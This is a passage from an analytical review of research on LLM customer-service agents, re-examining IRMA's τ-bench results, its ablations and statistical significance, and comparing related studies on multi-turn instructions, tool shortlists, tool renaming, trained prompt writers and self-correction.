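| Method | Airline pass^1 | Airline pass^5 | Retail pass^1 | Retail pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMA | 0.452 | 0.300 (15) | 0.583 | 0.374 (43) |
| Function calling | 0.424 | 0.200 (10) | 0.605 | 0.261 (30) |
| ReAct | 0.396 | 0.180 (9) | 0.518 | 0.226 (26) |
| Self-reflection | 0.448 | 0.200 (10) | 0.511 | 0.183 (21) |

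One table in the paper gives IRMA's airline pass^1 as 47.2%, but 45.2% matches the detailed results and the comparisons in the text. The paper also reports that IRMA scored 20 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.4 points higher than Claude 3.5 Haiku on airline tasks. Those two baselines used plain function calling and different models from IRMA's, so the gaps are weak evidence about the effect of input reformulation.

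In retail, with five attempts at each of 115 tasks, function calling succeeded in 348 of 575 conversations and IRMA in 335, yet IRMA solved 13 more tasks on all five attempts. The pass^k scores help explain this because they can be used to calculate how many tasks an agent solved exactly once, twice and so on. For function calling, pass^5 × 115 gives 30 tasks solved five times. Pass^4 × 115 is 35, and each task solved exactly four times adds 1/5 to that total, so there are 5 × (35 − 30) = 25 such tasks. Continuing down to pass^1 gives the whole distribution.

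| Method | Airline: always / sometimes / never solved | Retail: always / sometimes / never solved |
|---|---|---|
| IRMA | 15 / 16 / 19 | 43 / 48 / 24 |
| Function calling | 10 / 25 / 15 | 30 / 72 / 13 |
| ReAct | 9 / 24 / 17 | 26 / 69 / 20 |
| Self-reflection | 10 / 27 / 13 | 21 / 66 / 28 |

IRMA made the agent more consistent than function calling did. More tasks were solved on every attempt, but more were also never solved (24 against 13 in retail). One possible reason is that the helpers give similar advice each time. A checklist with the right rule would then help on every attempt, while a tool shortlist missing a necessary tool would make every attempt fail. Mishra and colleagues did not look into this, and pass^5 scores do not show the pattern because they count a task solved four times out of five the same as one never solved.

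An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks on every attempt, which is higher than IRMA's pass^5 of 30%. Some of IRMA's airline gain could come from acting less often, since its system prompt, FACT, requires the agent to ask questions and satisfy every listed rule before it calls a tool. Acting less often can't explain much of the retail result, because doing nothing passes only 6% of the retail tasks.

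### Scores without the faulty tasks

Mishra and colleagues report in their abstract that IRMA beat ReAct, function calling and self-reflection by 16.1, 12.7 and 19.1 percentage points in overall pass^5, which is the average of the airline and retail scores. These figures cover only the tasks left after they removed those with wrong answer keys or misbehaving simulated customers.

| IRMA's lead over | All tasks | Faulty tasks removed |
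|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 13.4 points | 16.2 points |
| Function calling | 10.7 points | 12.6 points |
| Self-reflection | 14.6 points | 19.2 points |

Removing faulty tasks is reasonable. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark with repaired tasks, reports that invalid tasks limit the score an agent can reach, no matter how capable its model is. But Mishra and colleagues also interpret the wider gaps as evidence that IRMA is more robust to hallucinations, and the counts do not support that.

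| Tasks solved five times out of five | Airline, all 50 | Airline, 31 left | Retail, all 115 | Retail, 105 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMA | 15 | 14 | 43 | 43 |
| Function calling | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| ReAct | 9 | 9 | 26 | 26 |

In retail, no count changed. IRMA's lead over function calling was 13 tasks before and after, and the percentage gap grew from 11.3 to 12.4 points only because the denominator fell from 115 to 105. In airline, the lead shrank from five tasks to four, while the percentage gap rose from 10 to 12.9 points. The paper's text says the average gap over function calling widened to 16.1 points, but that is the gap over ReAct.

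The 29 tasks that Mishra and colleagues removed allow a more direct test. Subtracting the filtered results from the full ones gives 23 successes in 145 conversations for IRMA, 26 for function calling and 24 for ReAct, so IRMA had no advantage on those tasks. This isn't conclusive either, because Mishra and colleagues suggest that IRMA responds safely when the answer key is wrong, and a correct response to such a task may well score zero. Someone would have to read the conversations to check.

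The 19.1-point lead over self-reflection also relies on inconsistent scores. The airline scores for IRMA, ReAct and function calling fit 34 tasks after the first round of removals and 31 after the second. The self-reflection scores fit 36 tasks both times, with 9 solved on every attempt after the first round and 10 after the second. Removing tasks can't increase the number solved, so at least one of the self-reflection rows must be wrong. If self-reflection kept all ten of its original successes among the 31 remaining tasks, IRMA's overall lead would be about 17 points. The 14.6-point lead on the full set is the safer figure.

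### How strong the self-reflection baseline was

The self-reflection pipeline is the study's only test of checking actions, so the study's evidence about checking depends on how well this pipeline was built. Its verifier model receives the planned call and the policy rules that the retriever model selects.

Mishra and colleagues do not mention giving the verifier the results of earlier lookups. Without them, it could not determine whether an order had been delivered or when a customer had booked a flight, and many of the policy's rules depend on such facts. A late check is useful mainly because these facts are available by then, so a verifier without them is a poor test of late checking.

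The verifier was also the same model as the agent, whereas later trials such as *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used stronger reasoning models to review GPT-4o's calls.

Self-reflection nearly matched IRMA's average in airline, succeeding in 112 of 250 conversations to IRMA's 113. But its results varied more between attempts, and it solved only 10 tasks in all five. In retail it did worse than plain ReAct at pass^5. A verifier that sometimes rejects a correct call could produce this pattern, because one wrong rejection in five attempts is enough to fail a task on pass^5. The paper doesn't report how often the verifier rejected a call or how often it was right.

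The comparison also changes several things at once. Besides its list of rules, IRMA has a list of the customer's messages, a tool shortlist and the FACT prompt. The retriever in the self-reflection pipeline does roughly the same job as IRMA's constraint agent. A cleaner experiment would give both systems the same prompt and list of rules, but show the list to the agent before it acts in one and to the verifier afterwards in the other. Mishra and colleagues did not run that experiment, so their result favours IRMA over one particular checker but doesn't settle whether helping an agent before it acts is generally better than checking its actions afterwards.

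### Which parts of IRMA helped

Mishra and colleagues also ran ablations, which are trials with some parts of a system taken out. They used only the airline tasks.

| Modules in use | pass^1 | pass^5 | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.416 | 0.16 | 8 |
| Constraints | 0.416 | 0.14 | 7 |
| Tools | 0.424 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Memory and constraints | 0.428 | 0.22 | 11 |
| Memory and tools | 0.448 | 0.12 | 6 |
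| Constraints and tools | 0.380 | 0.16 | 8 |
| All three | 0.452 | 0.30 | 15 |

With any single module, the agent solved fewer tasks than plain ReAct, which solved 9. Even with a list of the relevant rules, which the prompt engineers had found so useful, it solved only 7. Of the partial versions, only the one combining memory and constraints did better than function calling, which solved 10.

The tool shortlist had the least consistent effect. Adding it to memory lowered the count from 8 to 6, adding it to constraints raised it from 7 to 8, and adding it to both together raised it from 11 to 15. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the modules complement each other. They may be right, since a shortlist might be more useful to an agent that also sees the rules and the whole request. But with counts this small, chance could produce the same pattern.

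The FACT prompt seems to have mattered at least as much as the modules. When Mishra and colleagues kept all three modules but replaced FACT with the standard ReAct prompt, pass^5 fell from 0.30 to 0.22.

| Version | Successful conversations out of 250 | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 99 | 9 |
| ReAct prompt with the three modules | 100 | 11 |
| FACT prompt with the three modules (IRMA) | 113 | 15 |

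Under the ReAct prompt, the memory, rules and tool suggestions together produced one more successful conversation in 250. Of the six tasks that IRMA gained over plain ReAct, four came only when the prompt was changed to tell the agent to ask the customer before acting. On these figures, that instruction helped more than the three additions did, which weakens the argument that an agent mainly needs the right rules and tools in its prompt.

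However, the prompt swap doesn't isolate the effect of the follow-up questions. FACT also explains what the "memory", "constraints" and "tool_suggested" tags mean and how to use their contents, and it includes rules on placeholders and conflicting data. The ReAct prompt doesn't explain the tags, so an agent using it may have made poor use of the added text. To separate these effects, the researchers could have kept FACT's description of the tags and removed only the instruction to ask questions.

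The paper also doesn't give scores for FACT without any modules, which would show what the modules add to it. It reports that FACT did better than ReAct and about as well as function calling, but that adding FACT to function calling caused a 12% drop in performance, so asking more questions evidently doesn't help every agent. The paper doesn't specify which domain or measure the drop refers to.

Finally, Mishra and colleagues repeated the airline trial using GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, for every part of IRMA. This time function calling had the higher average, 0.236 against IRMA's 0.208, but IRMA again had the higher pass^5, 0.06 (three tasks) against 0.02 (one task). They take this as a sign that IRMA's benefits carry over to smaller models.

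### What 50 tasks can support

According to the abstract, IRMA "significantly outperforms" the other methods, but the paper reports no significance tests or confidence intervals. Rough 95% intervals are 19% to 44% for 15 tasks out of 50 and 11% to 33% for 10 out of 50, so they overlap a good deal.

Since both agents attempted the same tasks, a better test looks only at the tasks that one agent solved every time and the other did not. Mishra and colleagues don't publish results for each task, but it is possible to work out the best case for IRMA. Suppose that IRMA's 15 airline tasks included all 10 of function calling's, so that the agents differed on five tasks and all five favoured IRMA. If the agents were equally good, each of those tasks would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all five favouring the same agent would be

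2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06

This is just above the conventional 0.05 threshold, so the airline lead over function calling is not statistically significant even under the most favourable assumption.

The evidence for the retail lead is stronger. The lead would be statistically significant if IRMA always solved at least 18 of the 30 tasks that function calling always solved, as part of its own 43. That seems likely, because some tasks are easier than others for any agent. The retail result is therefore fair evidence that GPT-4o succeeded more consistently with IRMA than with function calling.

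The ablations are much weaker evidence because they all use the airline tasks. The full system beat both the version with memory and constraints and the version with the ReAct prompt by four tasks. In the best case, the same calculation gives 2 × (1/2)⁴ ≈ 0.13 for each comparison.

The full system has identical scores in the main comparison and both ablations, so Mishra and colleagues evidently reused the same five runs. If those runs happened to go well, IRMA would look better than it is in all three comparisons.

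These results could be due to luck because the simulated customer behaves differently in each run. According to *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025), this adds significant variance to τ-bench results, since the customer can drift from its instructions or react to what the agent writes. A second set of five runs with each version would have shown how much the scores vary when the setup stays the same.

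### Later tests of IRMA

IRMA was much less successful when the group that built it later tested it on other models. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) ran it on τ-bench with four open Qwen models, ranging from 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, was the helper model throughout, so the smaller agents got advice from a much larger model. *FAMA* also introduced a self-reflection baseline, which analyses and revises the agent's intermediate outputs before the final response. The table gives pass^5 over five runs, in percent.

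| Main agent and domain | IRMA | ReAct | Function calling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, airline | 12.0 | 26.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, retail | 9.6 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, airline | 18.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, retail | 6.9 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 8.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 6.9 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, airline | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 14.0 |
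| Qwen2.5-72B, retail | 19.1 | 20.9 | 4.3 | 18.2 |

IRMA beat both ReAct and function calling in only two of the eight comparisons, and in one of those its lead was about one task. Self-reflection, which had performed so badly with GPT-4o, beat IRMA in five comparisons, lost in two and tied in one. With Qwen3-32B, IRMA scored below both ReAct and function calling in both domains.

The 26% for the smallest model with ReAct looks suspicious because it is far higher than any larger model's ReAct score in the same domain. A scoring flaw may be responsible. *J-tau* reports that the original scoring did not count empty and malformed outputs as failures, which inflated the scores of small models such as Qwen3.5-4B. An agent that breaks down without changing anything will often match the answer key in the airline domain. IRMA's overall record would still be poor without that row.

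Saeidi and colleagues also tried IRMA on two domains from τ-Trait, a related benchmark whose simulated customers have different personalities. On the 20 telehealth tasks, IRMA had a lower pass^5 than both ReAct and function calling with three of the four models, and tied for the lowest with the fourth. On the 18 telecom tasks, it beat both methods with one model.

Saeidi and colleagues' explanation is that using every helper all the time gives the agent too much to read. Their system, FAMA, first has language models analyse an agent's failures and then adds only the helpers that address the most common ones. It beat IRMA at pass^5 in seven of the eight τ-bench comparisons. Every τ-bench version kept the memory module, usually shortened to the last few customer messages, nearly all kept the constraint agent, and none used the tool shortlist. This fits the airline ablations with GPT-4o, where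 memory and constraints were the best pair. But the researchers chose the helpers by studying failures on the same tasks they used for testing, which probably inflates FAMA's scores.

In *LedgerAgent*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) compared IRMA with a system that gives the agent facts from the database, which IRMA does not. Ordinary code copies the result of each successful lookup into a structured record, the ledger, and puts the whole ledger in the prompt before every step. In most domains, code also checks each mutating call against the ledger. LedgerAgent scored 27.2% at pass^1 and 17.1% at pass^4, against 23.4% and 9.6% for IRMA.

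Uddin and colleagues don't name the model or the domains behind these figures, and they give no score for a plain agent under the same conditions, so the comparison can't show whether IRMA helped at all. It also doesn't separate the effect of the ledger, which is a form of input reformulation, from that of the check. The telehealth tasks give limited evidence about the ledger alone, because LedgerAgent had no check there. The average success rate rose with the ledger for all three models tested, for example from 15% to 25% with Kimi K2.5. But there were only 20 tasks, and pass^4 fell from 15.8% to 10% with GLM-5.

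### Whether IRMA costs less

Mishra and colleagues called IRMA more cost-effective than the alternatives, but they counted only conversation turns, which leaves out the helpers' work.

Saeidi and colleagues later measured how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the models generated and how long each task took. They used Qwen3-32B as the main agent.

| Agent | Airline tokens | Airline seconds | Retail tokens | Retail seconds |
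|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1,149 | 60 | 1,131 | 49 |
| IRMA | 3,511 | 150 | 3,980 | 112 |
| ReAct with the model's reasoning mode on | 5,730 | 221 | 4,623 | 190 |

IRMA generated more than three times as much text as ReAct and took more than twice as long. The helpers wrote over half of that text, and the main agent wrote nearly 50% more than it did under ReAct. IRMA was still cheaper than letting the model reason at length before each step.

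When Saeidi and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3-32B and added IRMA, the conversation exceeded the model's token limit in 13 airline runs and 23 retail runs, which they counted as failures. This never happened with ReAct. A model with a larger limit would avoid these failures but would still have to process the extra tokens.

These results don't show whether IRMA uses fewer tokens or less time than checking the agent's actions, which was the original claim. Saeidi and colleagues don't report tokens or time for their self-reflection baseline. Uddin and colleagues put token overhead at 53.1% for IRMA and zero for LedgerAgent, which does check actions. However, LedgerAgent's check is ordinary code, and the zero excludes the text its ledger adds to every prompt.

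Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard page, lists an agent with 83.1% accuracy on Princeton's own cleaned set of airline tasks. GPT-4o with IRMA averaged 62.6% on the 31 airline tasks that Mishra and colleagues kept. The two sets may contain different tasks, but the difference is large enough to suggest that switching from GPT-4o to a better model now improves accuracy more than adding IRMA did. It is unknown whether IRMA would improve such a model, because the only later trials that name their models used Qwen.

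## Other trials of restating requests and shortening tool lists

Other researchers have separately tested two parts of IRMA: restating the customer's requests and shortening the tool list. Some of their trials use newer models than GPT-4o or far longer tool lists than τ-bench's.

### Requests that arrive piece by piece

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse a model does when it receives an instruction gradually. They split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into small "shards". One arithmetic problem, for example, asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. GPT-4o-mini played the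 user and revealed at most one shard per message.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average than with the complete instruction. When the models got all the shards at once in a bulleted list, they kept about 95% of their original scores, so splitting the instruction lost little information. Some of the largest drops came in writing calls to a program's functions, the task closest to an agent's work. GPT-4o's score fell from 96.1 to 65.0, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 95.4 to 33.3.

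Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, guess the missing details, and then build on their guesses. A model's best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. In these tests, a model can still succeed after a wrong early answer, but a customer-service agent that acts on a guess may already have exchanged the wrong item.

They also tried two ways of repeating the user's words to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, on four of the six tasks. In one, every message repeated all the earlier shards, much as IRMA's memory module does. In the other, the user restated everything once, at the end.

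| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All shards in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One shard at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, repeating earlier shards | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, with a recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the earlier shards recovered about 18% of the loss for GPT-4o [(65.3 − 59.1) / (93.0 − 59.1)]. It recovered 31% for GPT-4o-mini, although Laban and colleagues put the benefit at 15–20%. The final recap recovered about half the loss, but a real system can't identify the customer's last message in advance.

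GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap than with the single list, although both give the model the same shards. One difference is that the recap follows a conversation full of the model's own wrong answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes math problems that models solved after the researchers removed the models' earlier replies. In some of the failures, a detail the model had invented in one reply carried over into several later ones. IRMA repeats the customer's messages but doesn't remove the agent's replies, so this source of error remains.

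Newer models have the same weakness, though it is somewhat less severe. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33% drop in accuracy. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

### Rewriting the conversation as one request

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replaced the conversation with a single request instead of adding to it. A language model called the Mediator reads the transcript and writes this complete request in the user's voice. A second model, the assistant, then answers it.

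The Mediator follows a short set of rules that another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks. Liu and colleagues used five examples from each kind of task for this comparison and removed them from the test set. The rules include collecting every number and detail the user gave, ignoring the assistant's replies, and putting the main question last.

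They tested the system on four of Laban's tasks, with the shards in a logical order instead of a random one, and ran each test five times.

| Model | Complete instruction | One shard at a time | With the rewrite | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

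GPT-5.2's average of 92.7 seems to be a mistake, since its scores on the four tasks average 91.1. If the average is 91.1, the rewrite recovered 57% of the loss.

The rewrite helped most with function calls, where all three models gained at least 40 points. GPT-5.2's score rose from 35.6 to 76.2, compared with 90.2 with the complete instruction. On database queries, the rewrite recovered only about a third of GPT-5.2's loss.

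Liu and colleagues also compared the rewrite with two more ordinary aids, using GPT-4o-mini. A summary of the conversation raised the average from 53.6 to 54.7. Mem0, a system that stores facts about the user and retrieves them when they seem relevant, raised it to 56.5, while the rewrite raised it to 73.9. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model still had the facts but failed to work out what the user wanted done with them. If so, a list of the customer's past messages would help little.

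But the rewrite also had the advantages of including rules drawn from similar tasks and leaving out the assistant's earlier mistakes. A fairer test would give the summariser the same rules, and would show the assistant its old replies in every condition or in none.

The method would also need changes before it could run a customer-service agent. The tests involved no database lookups, whereas an agent needs the results of its earlier calls as well as the customer's request. The assistant also sees only the Mediator's rewrite, so if the Mediator dropped a customer's condition, such as "only if the refund goes to my card", the assistant couldn't detect the omission. IRMA is safer in this respect because it keeps the customer's own words.

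### Can better models close the gap themselves?

Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't solve this problem on their own. They divide a model's performance into inferring what the user wants and carrying it out:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C), summed over every possible intent I

Here C is the conversation and R is the response. P(I | C) is the probability the model assigns to each intent after reading the conversation, and P(R | I) is the probability of the response if that intent is clear.

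If we assume, for simplicity, that a model always fails when it misreads the user, its success rate is the chance that it reads the user correctly times the chance that it completes a clear request. GPT-5.2 completes 91.1% of clear requests and 48.5% of gradual ones, so it would have read the user correctly in about 53% of the gradual ones (0.485 / 0.911). With the rewrite, it would have done so in about 80%.

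According to Liu and colleagues, users leave things out, so uncertainty about their intent, H(I | C), stays high however capable the model is. A larger model only gets better at guessing what an average user would want. They argue that the Mediator avoids this limit because its rules, drawn from past interactions, reflect how the user tends to express things.

This is true when the conversation lacks the information, such as Mei Davis's willingness to settle for one of her two requests. In these tests, though, the conversation contains what the model needs by the end. The user reveals every shard unless the model succeeds sooner, and models do nearly as well with a list of the shards as with the original instruction.

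Like IRMA's helpers, the Mediator can't add information that its input lacks. It produces its rewrite Û from the conversation and a fixed set of rules E, so

H(I | Û) ≥ H(I | C, E)

which means that someone who reads only the rewrite is at least as uncertain about the intent as someone who reads the conversation and the rules. The rules that Liu and colleagues print are general advice on reading a conversation and contain nothing about the current task. The Mediator is itself a language model, so its success shows that a language model can find the intent in these conversations. The assistant could in principle learn to do the same.

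Liu and colleagues also cite Laban's results as showing a constant loss of about 60% across models of every size. They appear to have misread the figure, because the models kept roughly 60% of their scores and lost between 34% and 50%. Still, the most capable models of 2025 lost about as much as far smaller ones, which is some evidence that size alone doesn't help much.

The claim about training fares worse. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages:

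1. The model learns from example conversations to wait or ask for missing details, and to answer only when it has them all.
2. The original model reads all the shards in one list, while the model in training gets them one at a time. The training then pushes the second model's final answer towards the first one's.

The teacher in the second stage is the same model with a better-organised input, not a stronger model. On math problems given gradually, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 44.7 to 71.7, close to the 71.5 it had scored when it received the shards as a list. The five models recovered 75–100% of their losses. After a little more training on function calls, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 42.4 to 85.0 on that task. The smallest model also improved, but its score with the list fell by 7.6 points. The simulated users were cooperative, so real customers may be harder to handle.

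Chen and colleagues also tried four remedies that need no training, such as telling the model to wait for all the details or having a judge decide when it may answer. These helped little or made the results worse. Training Llama-3.1-8B only to wait and ask, without the second stage, raised its score to 55.6. Knowing when to ask therefore accounts for part of the gain, but the model also had to learn to combine the details it received.

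A rewriter is a useful workaround when a developer can't retrain the model. It will help less as models get better at handling requests that users explain gradually.

### How accuracy changes with the number of tools

Every extra tool lengthens the prompt and gives the model another chance to choose wrongly.

*HumanMCP* (2026) reports that three small models each lost 9 to 10 percentage points as the tool list grew from 10 to 100. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that accuracy on the public ToolBench collection fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640. In its tests with tools from Alibaba's cloud service, the list no longer fitted in the model's context once it reached 752 tools. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier tests that showed the same decline with up to 11,100 tools, and others in which accuracy fell as researchers added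 tools with similar meanings.

Retrieval can keep the list short. A search program compares the request with the tool descriptions and passes only the best matches to the model. In the cloud study, the best retrieval method gave the model 15 candidates out of 3,616 tools, and the model chose correctly 81.6% of the time. With two older retrieval methods, its accuracy was 72.1% and 70.6%.

*TRACER* (2026) predicts the next tool from the calls the agent has already made. Its test used 128 tools based on τ²-bench's retail and telecom domains, with a new shortlist of five at every step.

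Tool definitions and results can take up more than 50,000 tokens before an agent has read the request, according to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*. With Anthropic's Tool Search Tool, Claude starts with little more than a search function and looks up other tools as it needs them. A Chinese version of the announcement, *advanced tool use* (2026), gives the results of Anthropic's internal tests.

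| Model and source | Every tool listed | Shortlist or search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (*TRACER*) | 57.2% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (*advanced tool use*) | 49% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (*advanced tool use*) | 79.5% | 88.1% |

The GPT-5.4 figures measure how often the model picked the right tool, not how often it completed the customer's task. The Claude figures come from a different test, so the rows aren't comparable.

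Opus 4.5 gained about a third as much as Opus 4, which suggests stronger models handle long lists better. Shorter lists still save money when accuracy hardly changes. In Anthropic's example, search reduced the text Claude read before starting work from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. TRACER cut the prompt by 80% at each step.

These results give little support for using a shortlist on the original τ-bench, whose retail domain has only about 15 tools. At that length, the model in the cloud study did best with every tool listed. IRMA's tool module had little to remove, which may be why it helped inconsistently in the ablations.

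### The cost of a missing tool

A shortlist helps only if it contains the right tool. The ToolBench figures give a rough break-even point. If the model picks correctly 92.4% of the time from 15 tools and 78.2% of the time from all 640, a shortlist of 15 must include the right tool at least

0.782 / 0.924 ≈ 85%

of the time to be worth using. The real threshold is probably higher, because retrieval fills the list with tools that resemble each other, and those are harder to tell apart than 15 random ones.

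The more calls a task takes, the more likely it also is that a shortlist will miss the right tool at least once. If a fresh shortlist contained the right tool 95% of the time at each of the seven calls in the Davis conversation, and misses were independent, all seven shortlists would contain the right tool only 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% of the time. If the system instead makes one shortlist and keeps it, the list can leave out a tool that the agent will need only later, as *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) notes.

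A longer list is less likely to miss a tool, but it brings back the original problem. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) illustrates this with document search. When the researchers gave the model 100 results, at least one was almost always relevant, but its answers became 10 to 16 points less accurate and token use rose tenfold.

The usual measure of success can hide how poor a long list is. The same paper describes an agent with 58 tools, of which about four matter for a given task. A list of 20 tools picked at random would include at least one of those four 83% of the time:

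1 − C(54,20) / C(58,20) ≈ 0.83

It would include all four only about 1% of the time. The second number matters more for a task that needs several tools, such as Ana Ruiz's exchange, which called for five. For this reason, *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026) argues that a retriever should choose tools as a set instead of scoring each one separately.

Retrieval also depends on how well developers describe their tools. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), which tested a shortlist of three tools from a set of 121, lists badly described tools as a limitation because the search will find them too rarely.

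Leaving the right tool off the list matters less if the agent can recover. Claude can search again if its first search doesn't find the right tool, and TRACER makes a new list after every call. IRMA makes a new list only when the customer writes, and tells the agent to use only the tools on it. On this evidence, a system with few tools should list them all, and one with hundreds should let the agent ask for more.

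### Rewriting the tools themselves

Instead of hiding tools, a developer can make them easier to recognise. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, noticed that small models often call tools that don't exist but have plausible names. Their method, PA-Tool, gives each tool and argument a name that the model itself would be likely to choose:

1. The model reads a description of the tool and proposes a name 32 times.
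2. A program counts how many of the other proposals are similar to each one. If the longest proposal has 20 letters, two names count as similar when at most four single-letter changes turn one into the other.
3. The name with the most similar proposals becomes the tool's new name.

For example, "Figlet", a tool that draws text in large letters, was renamed "ascii_converter". Developers who compared the old and new names without knowing which was which preferred the new one in about half the cases and the old one in about 10%.

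With the new names, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in choosing tools on the RoTBench benchmark rose from 58.1% to 68.6%. On another benchmark, it invented 80% fewer tool names. Larger models gained less on average because they make this mistake less often.

The benefit shrank when the models had to complete whole conversations. Lee and colleagues ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times with each of four models, which failed most of the tasks regardless of what the tools were called. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose the most, from 6.8% to 9.7%, while Qwen2.5-3B's rose only from 3.7% to 3.8%. Llama-3.1-8B's naming errors fell from 115 to 98, and its success rate rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

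Another way to stop the model from inventing tool names is to restrict its output so that it can write only valid ones. On RoTBench, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 49.5% to 78.1%, while renaming raised it only to 55.2%. Results on the other benchmark were mixed, perhaps because the model can still choose the wrong tool from the valid names.

Rewriting tool descriptions has less predictable results than renaming tools. EasyTool, which rewrites descriptions for clarity, worked better than renaming for some Qwen models. But when Llama-3.2-3B had to choose between similar tools, it scored 45.3% with EasyTool's descriptions, 55.0% with the original descriptions and 65.7% with PA-Tool's names. Developers who rewrite descriptions should therefore test them on the model they will use.

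### Training a model to write the prompt

Mishra and colleagues designed IRMA's prompts by hand. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, instead trained a model to write prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, writes instructions for the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, which attempts a batch of tasks. The small model's reward depends on how well the larger one does, so training makes successful kinds of instruction more likely. Training doesn't change the larger model, so the method suits models that a developer can use but not retrain.

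| Instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench's public prompt | 73.9% | 65.3% |
| Prompt found by GEPA, an automatic search method | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Prompt from the trained writer | 91.3% | 83.3% |

The trained writer's prompts included instructions to work through the steps in order, name the tool for each step, and, in the airline tasks, check facts with a tool call before deciding. These prompts apply to a whole domain, unlike IRMA's additions.

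The scores aren't comparable with IRMA's because Sayana and colleagues removed the simulated customer. The model received the customer's whole request and details in its first message, so it never had to collect them over several turns. Some tasks also changed. In one, the customer originally wanted to swap an air purifier for the cheapest model if they couldn't cancel it alone, but in the simplified version they wanted to cancel the whole order instead.

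The test was also small. The retail scores match 17 successes out of 23 tasks for the public prompt, 19 for GEPA and 21 for the trained writer. If those counts are right, even the trained writer's lead over the public prompt could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13 at best, by the calculation used for IRMA's ablations). The results suggest that better standing instructions can help an agent use its tools when it already has the full request, and that a program can find such instructions without a human prompt engineer.

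## Trials of checking the action instead

Researchers first had language models review their own answers, and later had a separate reviewer check an agent's tool calls before they ran. The early experiments went so badly that many people doubted the idea, but some of the later ones went much better.

### Self-reflection in 2023

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempted a task, wrote a note about what went wrong, and started again with its last few notes in the prompt. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 attempts. A simple rule made it stop and reflect, for example when it had taken more than 30 actions.

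This is hard to copy in customer service, where nobody can undo a real customer's flight cancellation the way the researchers could reset the game after each failure. In another test, on questions about Wikipedia articles, a program compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it had succeeded, but a company has no such answer key for customers' requests.

In Madaan, Tandon and colleagues' *Self-Refine* (2023), one model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, up to four times. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, such as making a dialogue response more engaging. But math scores rose almost not at all, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on the math answers was that everything looked good. Math gains were above five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

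*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the benefit depended on that kind of outside help. In the last column below, the program used the correct answer to stop the review as soon as the model was right. In the other columns, the model had to judge for itself.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
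|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school math | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school math | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the answer key, every score fell. The models could not reliably identify which of their answers were correct, so they replaced some correct ones.

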